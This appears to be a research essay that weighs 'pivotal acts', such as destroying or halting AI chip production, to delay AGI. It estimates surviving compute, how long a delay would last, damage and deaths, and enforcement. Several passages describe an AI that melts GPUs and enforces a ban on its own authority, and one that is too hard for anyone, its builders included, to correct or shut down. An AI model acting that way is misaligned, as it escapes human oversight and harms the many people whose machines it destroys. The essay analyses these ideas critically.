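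Smugglers have also brought finished chips into China. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that 660,000 H100e had been smuggled in by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent chance that the true figure is between 290,000 and 1.6 million. Nearly 300,000 of these appear in indictments and press investigations, though courts have not yet ruled on most of the allegations and some of the chips may never have reached China. In the largest case, American prosecutors accuse several employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia chips to a company that sent them on.

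The range is wide because nobody knows how much smuggling goes undetected. Epoch AI assumes that investigators have found about a quarter of it, based partly on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud, but allows for anything between 10 and 80 per cent. Its separate estimate from resales in China has a median of 700,000 H100e, compared with 530,000 from the alleged diversions. The two estimates support each other, but they are not fully independent because some of the same chips probably appear in both sets of evidence.

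Whether 660,000 is a large number depends on what the controls are for. It is about 3 per cent of the world's AI compute, so smuggling has not threatened the American lead. It is also roughly a third of all the compute in China, and more than six times what OpenAI was using at the end of 2023. If the controls were meant to keep every possible developer below some dangerous level of compute, a leak of that size might well mean they had failed. American rules also generally permit Chinese companies to use foreign data centres over the internet, and the estimate does not include that compute.

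The controls have held back Chinese models less than Chinese chips. Epoch AI says open models such as DeepSeek's are not far behind the leaders in quality. Nvidia's chips are a large part of the reason. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's chips but went back to Nvidia's when it could not complete the training run, even with Huawei's engineers there to help. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* reports that most of the computing for DeepSeek's users still takes place on Western hardware.

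The United States has also changed its policy repeatedly. In April 2025 it required a licence for the H20, which Nvidia had designed to comply with the earlier rules. China cut off rare-earth minerals and magnets in response to American restrictions. According to SemiAnalysis, US commerce secretary Howard Lutnick said the United States had to resume Nvidia's sales to get them back. The United States lifted the H20 restriction in July, and China then restricted imports of the chip. On 8 December the Trump administration announced that it would allow sales of the H200, which McGuire, in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, calls the most powerful AI chip the United States has ever approved for China. Epoch AI found that Huawei became China's leading source of AI compute on paper during the pause in official Nvidia exports.

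The controls have probably delayed China by years, but also given it a reason to build a complete supply chain of its own. Using only Chinese-made HBM, Huawei could produce about 1 million H100e in 2028. Epoch AI calculates that Huawei could produce 12 to 18 million in 2030 if China's memory industry grows much faster than most analysts expect. The world bought about 13 million in 2025. On that optimistic assumption, China, starting well behind and never obtaining an EUV machine, would need about eight years from the 2022 controls to match the world's 2025 output. It could buy much of its other equipment abroad in that time, which would be harder if the world's leading toolmakers had also stopped work.

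### How much would keep running

Even a complete halt to production would leave the existing chips running. The faster the industry has been growing, the fewer years of output those chips represent. If the total stock multiplies by *g* every year, the latest year's output is 1 − 1/*g* of the stock, and the stock equals *g*/(*g* − 1) years of output. Epoch AI reports that *g* was 2.6 in the latest year, so chips from the last twelve months make up 62 per cent of the stock, and the stock equals about 1.6 years of output.

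Most of the world's AI compute is very new, so stopping production early would prevent a great deal of it from being built. If growth continued at the same rate, the total would rise from 31 million H100e in mid-2026 to about 80 million by mid-2027. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom shipped Google chips equivalent to 2 million H100s, twice as many as in the quarter before and slightly more than all the compute in China at the end of 2025.

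But new chips also have most of their lives ahead of them. Suppose that the stock had always grown by a factor of *g* = 2.6 a year, that production stopped in mid-2026, and that every chip failed at the same age *L*. After *t* years, the share of all chips ever sold that still worked would be 1 − *g*<sup>−(*L* − *t*)</sup>. The table shows how much capacity would still work, in millions of H100e.

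| Years after production stops | Chips last 3 years | Chips last 6 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29 | 31 |
| 1 | 26 | 31 |
| 2 | 19 | 30 |
| 3 | 0 | 29 |
| 4 | 0 | 26 |
| 5 | 0 | 19 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 |

Real chips would fail gradually, not all at the same age, so some would last much longer than the table assumes. The six-year column is also probably closer to what would happen. Epoch AI found that developers published the last frontier model trained on a leading chip a median of 3.9 years after the chip's release, but they switched because newer chips did more work for the same money and electricity. Without newer chips, they would have no reason to switch. Owners would run the old chips until they broke, then use the broken ones for parts.

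On either assumption, at least 60 per cent of the compute would still be running two years after a complete stop, and Yudkowsky would expect rivals to have their own AGI by then. Cutting off new chips would therefore do little in those two years to prevent a rival from training an AGI on chips it already had.

Some chips would also already be in production. In its model of Huawei's production, Epoch AI assumes five months between starting a memory wafer and finishing the AI chip that uses it. If other companies take about as long, roughly another 10 million H100e would reach customers after a government banned new wafers but let factories finish those already started. If the intervention instead targeted ASML, further up the supply chain, factories could keep making chips for years with the machines they had.

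### Who would run short

The leading developers would be the least affected at first. Epoch AI tentatively estimates that OpenAI was using about 1.7 million H100e at the end of 2025, up from 400,000 a year earlier. Anthropic probably had over a million, and xAI had 600,000 to 700,000. Google owned far more than any of them, but its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, probably used slightly less than half. Meta owned about 2.3 million, which its laboratory also had to share. All five had several times what OpenAI had at the end of 2023, and all five could move chips from serving customers to training new models.

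A stop in chip production would end the rapid scaling of AI training fairly quickly. OpenAI has roughly quadrupled its computing power each year, about as fast as the compute used to train the largest models has grown. OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15 to 20 per cent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If the total stopped growing, they could keep quadrupling their share each year for only 14 to 16 months before they were using every AI chip in the world. In practice they would have to stop sooner, since other companies would not give up all of their chips. Epoch AI points out, however, that companies can research and train new models with a fixed amount of compute.

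Whether stopping chip production is enough depends on how much compute it takes to build a dangerous AGI, which nobody knows. If it takes a hundred times more than any developer has, closing the factories could prevent it for as long as they stayed closed and researchers found no method that needs much less compute. Closing them would be too late if one of the five already has enough.

Newcomers would be worse off, because a company without chips would have to rent them from the five large American firms that own most of the world's AI compute. Rental prices had already risen by about 30 per cent in 2026 while supply was still growing. OpenAI and Anthropic also rent most of their compute, so the companies they rent from would gain a great deal of power over them. Anthropic has already agreed to pay xAI up to $15 billion a year to use one data centre and part of another. Stopping production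 would reduce the number of groups that could build an AGI, which is part of the purpose of a pivotal act, but the groups most likely to build one first would remain.

Even with the smuggled chips, China had only about as much compute at the end of 2025 as OpenAI was using, and China's was spread across many companies. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that Huawei's AI data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has 7 per cent of the capacity of Colossus 2, the largest in the United States. A stop that covered SMIC and CXMT would therefore leave Chinese developers far behind the Americans.

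A stop that covered only TSMC and its partners would leave American developers with almost no new compute, while Chinese developers could still get chips from Huawei. About 990,000 of the chips Huawei is expected to make in 2026 could use Chinese memory. At half the speed of an H100, they would be the equivalent of roughly 500,000 H100s, nearly five times what OpenAI had at the end of 2023. Chinese developers would receive that much new compute every year, and more as the Chinese memory maker CXMT expanded. The American government and its allies, which host the narrowest chokepoints, would be using them against their own companies.

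## How long would a one-time blow last, and what would have to follow it?

Yudkowsky did not count a nuclear strike on every chip factory as pivotal, since within a generation people would have new factories or better algorithms. The world would be different by then, he wrote, but "it isn't obviously better".

The commenter who had raised the idea thought this undervalued the time. If disaster were close, a ten-year delay could give people 5 to 20 times as long to solve the alignment problem. The commenter asked whether Yudkowsky would count anything as pivotal apart from solving alignment itself. Yudkowsky named the ban on networked GPUs, because it would last until somebody chose to lift it. The commenter was counting the years gained, while Yudkowsky was considering what situation people would be in afterward. Ten years spent solving alignment would leave them better off, but if they spent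 the time rebuilding factories, they would face the same danger again, and algorithms would have improved.

In the replies under *“Pivotal Acts” means something specific*, one person argued that a delay of a few years can be pivotal if somebody has a plan that will succeed provided humanity survives that long, such as a six-year plan for a six-year delay. Without such a plan, the people causing the delay must be able to extend it for as long as they need. The replier preferred an extendable delay, distrusting any assumption that people will manage something very new within a set number of years. Another reader proposed delaying AGI by ten years and solving alignment in that time. This reader expected alignment to become much easier once people knew what AGI looked like, but still too hard to solve within OpenAI's lead at the time, which was about six months.

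Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the AI Futures Project, a non-profit research group, wants to delay superintelligence until 2040 so that the world is ready for it. The group would do this by slowing research, making AI laboratories more transparent, and spreading power among more companies and countries.

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models a single laboratory that pauses its AI at one level of capability. If the laboratory learns nothing and its compute doesn't grow, the pause only adds risk, because its existing AI could cause a disaster in any month. If compute grows during the pause, the laboratory can catch up afterwards and spend less time at the more dangerous levels. In the paper's scenario, a 12-month pause at the start adds 0.028 to the accumulated hazard and later avoids 0.201, but a pause that begins after about month 13 raises the total. The benefit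 could disappear if moving faster makes each step disproportionately more dangerous.

Unlike a pause, destroying chip factories would prevent compute from piling up. But algorithms would keep improving, and developers could apply all the improvements at once when new chips arrived.

### How fast the delay runs out

Suppose that after the blow a dangerous system needs *R* times as much compute as anyone can gather, and that better methods divide this requirement by *g* every year. After *t* years the requirement has fallen by a factor of *g*<sup>*t*</sup>. The surviving hardware is enough once *g*<sup>*t*</sup> = *R*, so the delay in years is

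*t* = ln *R* / ln *g*

If the surviving hardware is a thousandth of what the system needs and *g* is 3, the delay is 6.91 / 1.10, or about 6.3 years. The table gives the delay for other values.

| Yearly fall in the compute needed (*g*) | Shortfall of 10 | Shortfall of 1,000 | Shortfall of 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 2.1 years | 6.3 years | 12.6 years |
| 6-fold | 1.3 years | 3.9 years | 7.7 years |
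| 10-fold | 1.0 years | 3.0 years | 6.0 years |
| 16-fold | 0.8 years | 2.5 years | 5.0 years |
| 60-fold | 0.6 years | 1.7 years | 3.4 years |

Destroying more hardware adds little to the delay. Each further tenfold cut in the surviving chips adds 2.1 years at the slowest rate in the table and less than seven months at the fastest. Slowing research adds much more, because halving ln *g* doubles the whole delay.

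The table also leaves out rebuilding. TSMC needed four and a half years for its first advanced Arizona factory. In that time, better methods would cut the compute requirement about 140-fold at the 3-fold annual rate and about 3,000-fold at the 6-fold rate. At the faster rate, they would make up for a thousandfold shortfall before the first new factory opened. An attack on factories alone might create no shortfall, since existing chips would keep running.

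### Where the rates come from

The 3-fold figure comes from a 2024 paper by Anson Ho and colleagues on language models from 2012 to 2023. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), a later paper by Ho and colleagues, combines many tests into one capability score. It estimates how much extra compute raises the score by comparing models of different sizes that their developer trained with the same recipe, then attributes the rest of the improvement to better methods. Its central estimate is that the compute needed to reach a given score falls 6-fold each year. With training compute held fixed, the score would still rise by about 0.3 points a year, compared with 0.55 for the leading models, whose compute is growing. But only three families of models, all from Meta, were suitable for the comparison, and the estimates from them range from no improvement to 50-fold.

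MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives the two highest rates. For each of a series of capability levels, it fits a line through the models that had reached that level with the least training compute so far. The median slope is 16-fold a year, and a subjectively weighted average is about 60-fold. The paper's forecast for the following year was 20-fold, with an 80 per cent interval from 2-fold to 200-fold. For a thousandfold shortfall, that interval implies a delay of between sixteen months and ten years.

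In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Ho has since raised his estimate to about 10-fold, with an 80 per cent interval of 2-fold to 50-fold, though he says his answer might change from day to day. Some trend lines like MIRI's are based on so few models that they imply absurd rates, such as 30,000-fold a year. Developers also tune models to do well on tests, which makes progress look faster than it is.

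Distillation trains a small model on a larger one's output. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 per cent of the larger model's abilities for 3 per cent of the compute used to train it. Gains like this help people catch up with an existing model, but don't necessarily help them reach a level that no model has reached. The fastest rates may therefore be wrong if nobody has an AGI. They fit better if the careful group has built one and a rival can copy it or learn from its output.

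### Would research slow down too?

All these rates come from years when researchers had more and more compute. After the blow they would have far less, both for training models and for running experiments to find out which ideas work.

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) assumes that compute for experiments, rather than the number of researchers, sets the pace of algorithmic progress. If the pace is proportional to that compute, losing nine-tenths of it makes every delay in the table ten times as long. A thousandfold shortfall at the 6-fold rate would last 39 years instead of 3.9, and longer if good ideas become harder to find. The paper makes this assumption partly to keep the model simple, and the assumption would be wrong if AI systems could speed up research without extra compute.

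In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, MIRI researcher Peter Barnett (2025) examines how much compute it took to discover 36 improvements used in training two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. About half would still have been possible if nobody had been allowed more than eight H100s. Nine needed almost no calculation because they were faster ways of doing the same mathematics, though testing some of them still took many chips. On this evidence, scattered chips could support a good deal of research.

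Barnett's method probably underestimates the compute that research needs, because it counts only the experiments reported in the original papers. It leaves out failed attempts and most later work to confirm that an idea still helps in larger models. It also gives minor and major improvements equal weight. In Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, a University of Chicago team found that the largest advances needed large amounts of compute to develop and validate. On the other hand, researchers with few chips would presumably use them more carefully than the researchers Barnett studied.

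Some discoveries take little compute to make but are valuable only at large scale. The transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, came out of experiments on a single machine with eight chips. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) compared it with the older LSTM design and found that its advantage grows with compute. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a higher one. Ho's 2024 paper had attributed a 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023 to better methods. At small scales, Gundlach and colleagues could account for less than a hundredfold. Over eleven years, the first figure works out to 2.5-fold a year and the second to at most 1.5-fold. At 1.5-fold a year, a thousandfold shortfall would last about 17 years.

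But the experiments were extremely small. The largest used about 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP, while one H100 running at full speed for a year can do about 3 × 10<sup>22</sup>, or 30,000 times as much. Anyone who kept even a few chips would be working at a larger scale than the experiments in which progress looks slow.

A comparison in Epoch AI's article is closer to the scale that matters. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b took as much compute to train as GPT-3, released five years earlier, but does much better on a broad test of knowledge. That suggests training becomes 2 to 5 times more efficient each year, so making up a thousandfold shortfall in compute would take roughly four to ten years. The delay may be longer, because OpenAI had by then learned a great deal from much larger models. It could be decades, but nobody planning a strike could safely count on more than a few years.

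### Three attacks on nuclear programmes

The formula also assumes that the people targeted don't try harder afterwards. Attacks on nuclear programmes give some idea of how targets respond.

Israeli aircraft destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor in June 1981, before it began operating. Israel's government said the strike had kept Saddam Hussein from getting a bomb. Critics reply that the reactor was poorly suited to making weapons material, and that French technicians and international inspectors would have made cheating difficult. After the attack, Saddam put much more money and staff into a secret programme to enrich uranium, which inspectors uncovered only after the 1991 Gulf War. Defenders of the strike point out that Iraq still had no bomb ten years later. Both sides may be right, since the attack closed one route to a bomb but made Iraq more determined to find another.

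Stuxnet, a computer worm discovered in 2010, damaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant. Most experts attribute it to the United States and Israel. Iran appears to have lost about 1,000 of roughly 9,000 machines. American officials privately estimated that this delayed Iran's nuclear program by 18 months to two years. Outside analysts doubted that estimate because Iran soon replaced the machines and its stock of enriched uranium kept growing.

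In June 2025 Israel and then the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites. President Trump said the American strikes had "obliterated" their targets. In a preliminary assessment, the Pentagon's intelligence agency estimated that they had delayed Iran's nuclear program by a few months, but in July the Pentagon put the delay at one to two years. The head of the International Atomic Energy Agency thought Iran could be enriching uranium again within months. Iran also had more than 400 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. After the strikes inspectors could not confirm where it was, and Iran then suspended its cooperation with them.

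Part of the disagreement is about whether to measure the time needed to rebuild an industry or the much shorter time needed to make one bomb from surviving material. Similarly, rebuilding the chip industry would take longer than training one dangerous model on surviving chips. AI is the harder case in one important respect, because the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability falls several-fold every year, while the amount of uranium needed for a bomb doesn't. However, the chip industry is much more concentrated than a nuclear programme that a state can hide under a mountain, so it would be harder to rebuild in secret.

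### What has to continue

One reader of *Pivotal Acts might Not be What You Think they are*, a 2023 forum post, said the standard example of a pivotal act is an AI that melts all the world's GPUs and then shuts down. Another reader objected that the AI could not shut down until the world reached some safer state. Until then, it would have to deal with everyone who wanted their GPUs back, so it would need to have governments on its side or be very hard to stop. But if nobody could ever stop it, the reader added, humanity would lose most of what aligned AI could offer.

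Whoever enforces the ban must first be able to detect violations. According to *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), governments that wanted to restrain AI development by treaty would need to prohibit training runs above a certain amount of compute, move all large groups of AI chips into monitored data centres, and track new chips as they left the factory. Each government would also have to let rivals check that it was complying.

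This cannot work for long if algorithms keep improving. Suppose a dangerous model currently takes a million chips to train. One chip would be enough after 12.6 years at the slowest rate of improvement and 3.4 years at the fastest, as the last column of the table shows. Barnett thinks control of compute would probably become infeasible at about that point. He concludes that governments would probably need to restrict research as well to make the restraint last more than a few months. They might keep a register of AI researchers and interview them regularly about their work. Few people can advance the leading models, so a state that recruited them for a secret project would have trouble hiding it. But researchers could move to a country that refuses to cooperate, and interviews are little use once AI systems can do the research.

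The proposal began with hardware but has become one for watching scientists. Attacking hardware alone would not be enough to last until 2040, the AI Futures Project's date. Even if the compute requirement fell only 3-fold a year from July 2026, it would shrink by a factor of nearly three million by then. A single attack would have to leave developers with less than about a three-millionth of the compute they needed in July 2026, and they would have to build no new chips for more than thirteen years. Slowing research directly, as the group proposes, is far more promising.

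Enforcers who find a forbidden project must also have the authority to stop it, even in a country that never agreed to the ban. Barnett expects a treaty to need a credible threat of consequences, up to military force. He thinks leaders frightened enough to restrain their own AI developers would probably be frightened enough to carry out the threat. That is plausible for the first few years. But if the ban worked, leaders would see no disasters to keep them frightened, and a new generation might see only the ban's drawbacks.

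The forum post argues that any method of preventing a misaligned AGI requires a great deal of control over the world, and that people who prefer regulation often overlook this. Effective regulation would indeed take a lot of power, but voters and courts can correct a regulator that goes wrong, while a team whose AI enforces the ban by itself is accountable to nobody outside it.

The ban must also survive attempts to end it. If the major governments support it, enforcers have to withstand smugglers and a few hostile states. If the governments oppose it, the enforcing system has to withstand all of them, and a system that hard to stop may also be impossible for its builders to correct or shut down if it malfunctions.

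A pivotal act carried out by an AGI faces a further difficulty that an earlier government shutdown could avoid, because at least one catastrophically dangerous model, the AGI itself, would already exist. Barnett wants governments to act before anyone trains such a model. Training a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 GPUs, but running it takes only a few, and the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) of the top open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary disk. Nobody knows how to prove to a rival that every copy is gone. The AGI's owners would have to guard it from theft for as long as the ban lasted. If a rival had nearly finished training its own, the owners would have to search for small groups of chips as well as large ones.

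### Pressure from inside

In *Shutting down all competing AI projects*, Thomas Cederborg argues that stopping every rival may gain very little time, because somebody must eventually have the power to lift the ban, and the people who hold that power may disagree with one another.

To isolate the problem, he assumes nearly everything else has gone right. A group of people have repeatedly improved a method for making themselves smarter, trying each version on only a quarter of the group in case of side effects. They build a limited AI that uploads them, permanently removes the threat from all other AI projects, and keeps them sane. It also guarantees that their next AI will pursue whatever goal they give it. A majority can vote to launch that next AI, which will act on its own authority. A majority can also vote to take away some members' votes.

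The newest and smartest members then realise that the latest improvement has changed their values. The others may take away these members' votes if they find out, and if the group goes on improving itself, people with yet other values will take over. The newest members therefore have a reason to push for an early launch, using a popular goal that nobody has checked thoroughly. They are also best able to persuade the rest, and could truthfully argue that waiting is dangerous because future improvements might change people's values.

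The members might choose a bad goal despite their intelligence, since giving an AI a goal and judging whether that goal is good are different skills. Cederborg's example is a version of coherent extrapolated volition, Yudkowsky's proposal that an AI should do what humanity would want if people knew more and thought more clearly. This version would have given extra influence over the AI to people who wanted to hurt others. Nobody noticed the flaw for years, even though the proposal was fairly prominent.

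The scenario has many unlikely details, and Cederborg concedes that each one makes it less probable. He includes them to show that at least one path leads from a perfect ban to a rushed launch, and he doesn't estimate how likely such paths are. His other scenario needs much less invention, since no one has been uploaded or has hidden motives. A large population controls the limited AI, and launching the next one takes a two-thirds vote in a referendum. One side has the votes today but loses a little support every year, so it launches its preferred AI while it still can. Outgoing majorities in ordinary politics often hurry to settle matters before they lose power.

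Cederborg originally claimed in the post's title that a pivotal act might not buy a lot of time. A commenter objected that an act must buy ample time to be pivotal. Another reader pointed out that Arbital's examples of pivotal acts include uploading fifty researchers, even though the researchers might fail. Cederborg's ban would also count under the narrower definition in *AGI Ruin*, because it stops other people from building a world-destroying AI, though the ban's owners could still build one.

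A fixed waiting period would remove some of this pressure. If nobody could lift the ban for twenty years, no faction would gain by hurrying until near the end. But the rule would work only if nobody could change it, so people who solved alignment after five years would have to wait another fifteen. Any faction that expected to lose its majority soon after the twentieth year would also have the same reason to hurry when the ban ended.

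## What damage and retaliation would follow?

Anyone who enforced a ban on AI chips would begin by destroying or disabling other people's machines, and most of those people are not trying to build AGI. The leading laboratories were using well under half of the running chips at the end of 2025, so most of the damage from a ban enforced then would have fallen on other users. The five American companies that own most of the world's AI compute would lose the most. Their combined share was 63 per cent in early 2024 and has grown since, according to Epoch AI. Other users' share of the damage may shrink, because Epoch AI reports that OpenAI and Anthropic added compute faster than the rest of the industry in 2025.

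The harm depends mostly on which chips fail. If only AI chips failed, ordinary computers could keep working because they run on CPUs, but very little in a modern economy could function without CPUs.

| What would suffer | If only AI chips fail | If ordinary processors fail too |
|---|---|---|
| AI services | Chatbots and coding assistants stop, apart from small models on phones and laptops | Those stop as well |
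| Cloud computing | Customers lose rented AI capacity but keep storage, email and websites | Most business software stops |
| Science | Protein prediction and many large simulations stop | Laboratories lose their instruments and data |
| Medicine | Some scanners and image-reading software fail | Hospitals lose records, monitors and ventilators |
| Finance | Banks lose some fraud detection and risk models | Card payments, cash machines and trading stop |
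| Logistics | Firms lose some forecasting and warehouse robots | Ports and airlines lose scheduling, and many vehicles won't start |
| Defence | Forces lose image analysis and some simulation | Forces lose radar, communications and command systems |

Even the first column includes part of the American nuclear weapons programme. El Capitan, the supercomputer that the United States uses to simulate its nuclear weapons, runs on tens of thousands of AMD processors from the same family as the company's AI chips, so an attack on all AI chips would disable it on the first day. A swarm could also melt ordinary processors by accident, which would push the damage into the second column.

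### The bill for AI chips alone

The best starting point is Nvidia's data-centre revenue, which came to about $466 billion in the 21 months to 25 October 2026. Nvidia (2026) reported $193.7 billion for the year to 25 January 2026. Its next report gave $75.2 billion for the quarter to 26 April, and its August report gave $89.0 billion for the quarter to 26 July. Revenue for the quarter to 25 October was $107.6 billion, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026).

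If the world's AI compute grows 2.6-fold a year, chips from the last 21 months make up about 81 per cent of it. Scaling up to include older chips gives $575 billion for Nvidia's products. Nvidia had supplied about two-thirds of all capacity by late 2025, so if other designers' chips cost as much for the same computing power, the world's stock would cost about $870 billion. Those chips probably cost less, since Google, for example, has its own made and doesn't pay Nvidia's profit margin. The Nvidia figure also includes networking equipment, which might survive. For the chips alone, $600 billion to $900 billion seems reasonable.

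Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* gives a compatible but much vaguer figure of tens of billions of dollars a quarter, excluding networking. Epoch AI points out that chip prices also exclude the cost of servers and buildings. Machines that melted only processors would leave most of the buildings standing, with little to run in them.

Replacement cost is a good measure of the loss only if the owners can buy new chips. At the sales rate of the second quarter of 2026, they could replace the whole mid-2026 stock in about 15 months, and the act would have failed. If the ban holds, the loss is the work the chips would have done and the industry that would have kept making them.

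Buyers presumably expect to earn back what they pay. To recover $600 billion to $900 billion over the three to six years that an AI chip lasts, they need $100 billion to $300 billion a year. If electricity, buildings and staff cost as much again, the services bring in at least $200 billion to $600 billion a year. A lasting ban would also end the sale of new chips. Nvidia's data-centre sales alone were running at about $430 billion a year in October 2026, though some of its suppliers could switch to other work.

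Share prices would fall much further than output. Bloomberg Economics (2026), in a study of a possible war over Taiwan, puts the combined market value of TSMC's ten largest customers at $14 trillion. A fall of 30 to 60 per cent would wipe out $4.2 trillion to $8.4 trillion. Adding this to the other losses would count some of them twice, because share prices already reflect the profits investors expect, including those from AI. But people who lose money on shares spend less. If they cut annual spending by three cents for each dollar lost, a fairly conventional assumption, spending would fall by about $130 billion to $250 billion a year.

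| Part of the estimate | Only AI chips destroyed |
|---|---|
| Chips written off (once) | $600–900 billion |
| AI services lost (first year) | $200–600 billion |
| Sales of new Nvidia data-centre products lost (first year) | about $430 billion |
| Spending cut by shareholders (first year) | $130–250 billion |
| Total of the three yearly losses | about $0.8–1.3 trillion |

The world produces about $110 trillion of goods and services a year, so the yearly losses come to roughly 0.7 to 1.2 per cent of that. They would cause a serious recession in some countries, but most of the world's economy would keep working.

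The estimate could easily be too low. It values AI services at what they cost to supply, although many customers would pay more. It also leaves out the confusion in companies that have reorganised their work around AI, and a credit crisis. Tom's Hardware reports that Nvidia has committed to $390 billion of future purchases from suppliers and has guaranteed up to $118 billion of other companies' obligations, $105 billion of it for a single data-centre campus in Ohio that will serve OpenAI. About 93 per cent of Nvidia's revenue comes from data centres. If it could no longer sell to them, it would struggle to meet these commitments, and the losses would spread to memory makers, landlords and banks.

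The cost is also rising fast. Nvidia's data-centre revenue more than doubled in the year to October 2026, so the same act two years later might destroy several times as much.

### When ordinary computers fail too

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike released a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, which Microsoft said was less than 1% of all Windows machines. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and hospitals postponed operations. The insurance analysts Parametrix estimated that the 500 largest American companies, excluding Microsoft, lost $5.4 billion in total.

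If a hundred times as many machines had crashed, the same loss per machine would have come to $540 billion. The cost would probably be far higher. During the real outage, an airline whose computers had crashed could send passengers to one whose computers worked, and technicians could fix a crashed machine by deleting a file. Nobody could repair a melted processor, and the factories that make replacements also depend on computers.

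The chip shortage of 2021 lasted much longer. The consultancy AlixPartners estimated that carmakers built 7.7 million fewer vehicles and lost $210 billion in revenue that year because of it. Some of that revenue was only delayed, because buyers waited for a car or bought a used one. The shortage affected only new products, while existing cars, phones and bank computers went on working, so it is a much better guide to the loss of some chip factories than to the loss of computers.

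Bloomberg Economics estimates that losing Taiwan's factories would cut the world's supply of the most advanced logic chips by 62 per cent and of less advanced ones by 31 per cent. It assumes that production falls in line with chip supply, since a factory cannot ship a car that lacks an essential part. In a war between the United States and China, output outside China would fall by 75 per cent in advanced electronics and 65 per cent in other industries that build chips into their products. World output would be 9.6 per cent lower in the first year, a loss of $10.6 trillion. Output would fall by 23 per cent in South Korea, 14.7 per cent in Japan, 11 per cent in China and 6.6 per cent in the United States.

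That is roughly 8 to 14 times the estimate for AI chips alone. But the total also includes closed ports, a collapse of trade between the two sides and a financial panic, so destroying the same factories in peacetime might cost much less. The model does not account for stockpiles, which would reduce the losses, or for the full effect of a crash in AI shares, which would increase them.

More importantly, existing computers keep running in the model. In its extreme case, every industry that builds chips into its products stops work and world output falls by more than 15 per cent, but banks, telephone networks and power grids still work. There is no comparable model of a world without existing computers. The world produces about $2.1 trillion a week. If the loss of ordinary computers halved that, it would take about ten weeks for the damage to pass Bloomberg's figure for a whole year of war.

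None of these figures measures deaths. Researchers at the University of California, San Diego found signs of disrupted computer services at 759 of 2,232 American hospitals during the CrowdStrike outage, but they could not tell how many patients were harmed. In a ransomware attack, criminals lock a hospital's computers and demand money. Health researchers in Minnesota estimated that such attacks between 2016 and 2021 killed 42 to 67 elderly or disabled patients on Medicare, the American public insurance scheme. These deaths occurred even though the hospitals could send ambulances to neighbours with working computers.

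If ordinary processors failed everywhere, there would be no such neighbours. People would also die because pumps stopped, medicines ran out or food didn't reach the shops, and most of them would not be counted as victims. About 60 million people die each year, so a one per cent increase would mean 600,000 more deaths. Nobody knows whether the increase would be smaller or many times larger.

### Who would end up with the AI?

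In the 2021 discussion of melting GPUs, a commenter, apparently the computer scientist Wei Dai, asked Yudkowsky whether he expected a major government or a coalition to back the team. The commenter thought that without such backing, the nearest authority would immediately seize the team and its AGI and force the team to use it for other goals.

Yudkowsky largely agreed, since he saw no realistic political route to a pivotal act. He didn't expect the owners of any large AI laboratory, or their governments, to knowingly go along with one. The best options he could suggest were the emergency pact between Demis Hassabis and Singapore, or a team working in secret inside a company. He also accepted that the difficulty of a pivotal act includes whatever the people who carry it out must do to prevent a collapse afterwards.

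The commenter doubted that Singapore would be enough. Major governments would be tempted to take the AGI, and a small state that had just destroyed much of other people's property would face enormous legal and diplomatic pressure. Losing control of the AGI would be especially dangerous if it were only partly aligned, because its new owners might push it into work it could not do safely.

One person replied that few countries would want to threaten Singapore if its ally could find and melt any object it liked, but was unsure how far this was true. This ability might deter an invasion, but the team would then have to let its AI fight, or at least make others believe that it would. Even if the builders can trust their AI to recognise a graphics chip, they may not be able to trust it to fight an army without killing civilians.

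In the discussion of Critch's essay, one commenter expected every government on Earth to treat the team as an enemy, destroy it and rebuild the chip factories. To prevent that, the AI would need to be able to defeat all the world's armed forces, and the team would then have to govern, or persuade existing governments to do as it wished. The commenter doubted that an AI that could do all this safely would be much easier to build than one that could safely be given any task.

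A defender of pivotal acts replied that the team might not need military power, because an act need not anger governments. Propaganda written by an AGI might win governments over, or the team might release machines that destroyed GPUs, did little else and were extremely hard to get rid of. He offered these examples only to show the range of possibilities. The second example doesn't answer the objection very well, since governments could still capture the people who released the machines.

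The same defender thought that aiming to act alone was several orders of magnitude more likely to succeed than aiming for joint action by governments, even allowing for how others would react to the plan, but he gave no calculation. Another reader of Critch's essay said that a team with less political ability needs more technical ability, and vice versa. On that view, the prospect of seizure makes a pivotal act without government support much harder technically, because the team needs a more powerful AI to make up for its lack of allies.

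### Is melting chips an armed attack?

The United Nations Charter forbids states to use force against one another but allows a state to defend itself against an armed attack. In 1986, in Nicaragua's case against the United States, the International Court of Justice held that only the gravest uses of force, judged by their scale and effects, are armed attacks. The United States rejects this distinction and claims a right to defend itself against any unlawful use of force.

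If a state melted millions of chips, most governments could easily call it an armed attack because the physical destruction would be so extensive. Disabling the chips by computer, without damaging them, is harder to classify, but governments might still treat it as a use of force or an armed attack. In 2012 the State Department's legal adviser, Harold Koh, said that cyber operations would probably count as a use of force if they directly caused death, injury or significant destruction. France went further in 2019, saying that a cyberattack could be an armed attack if it caused considerable economic damage. The Netherlands said the same year that it could not rule out treating a very serious economic impact as a use of force.

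The label affects alliances as well as reputations. NATO's members have promised to treat an armed attack on one of them as an attack on all, and in 2014 they agreed that a cyberattack could trigger that promise.

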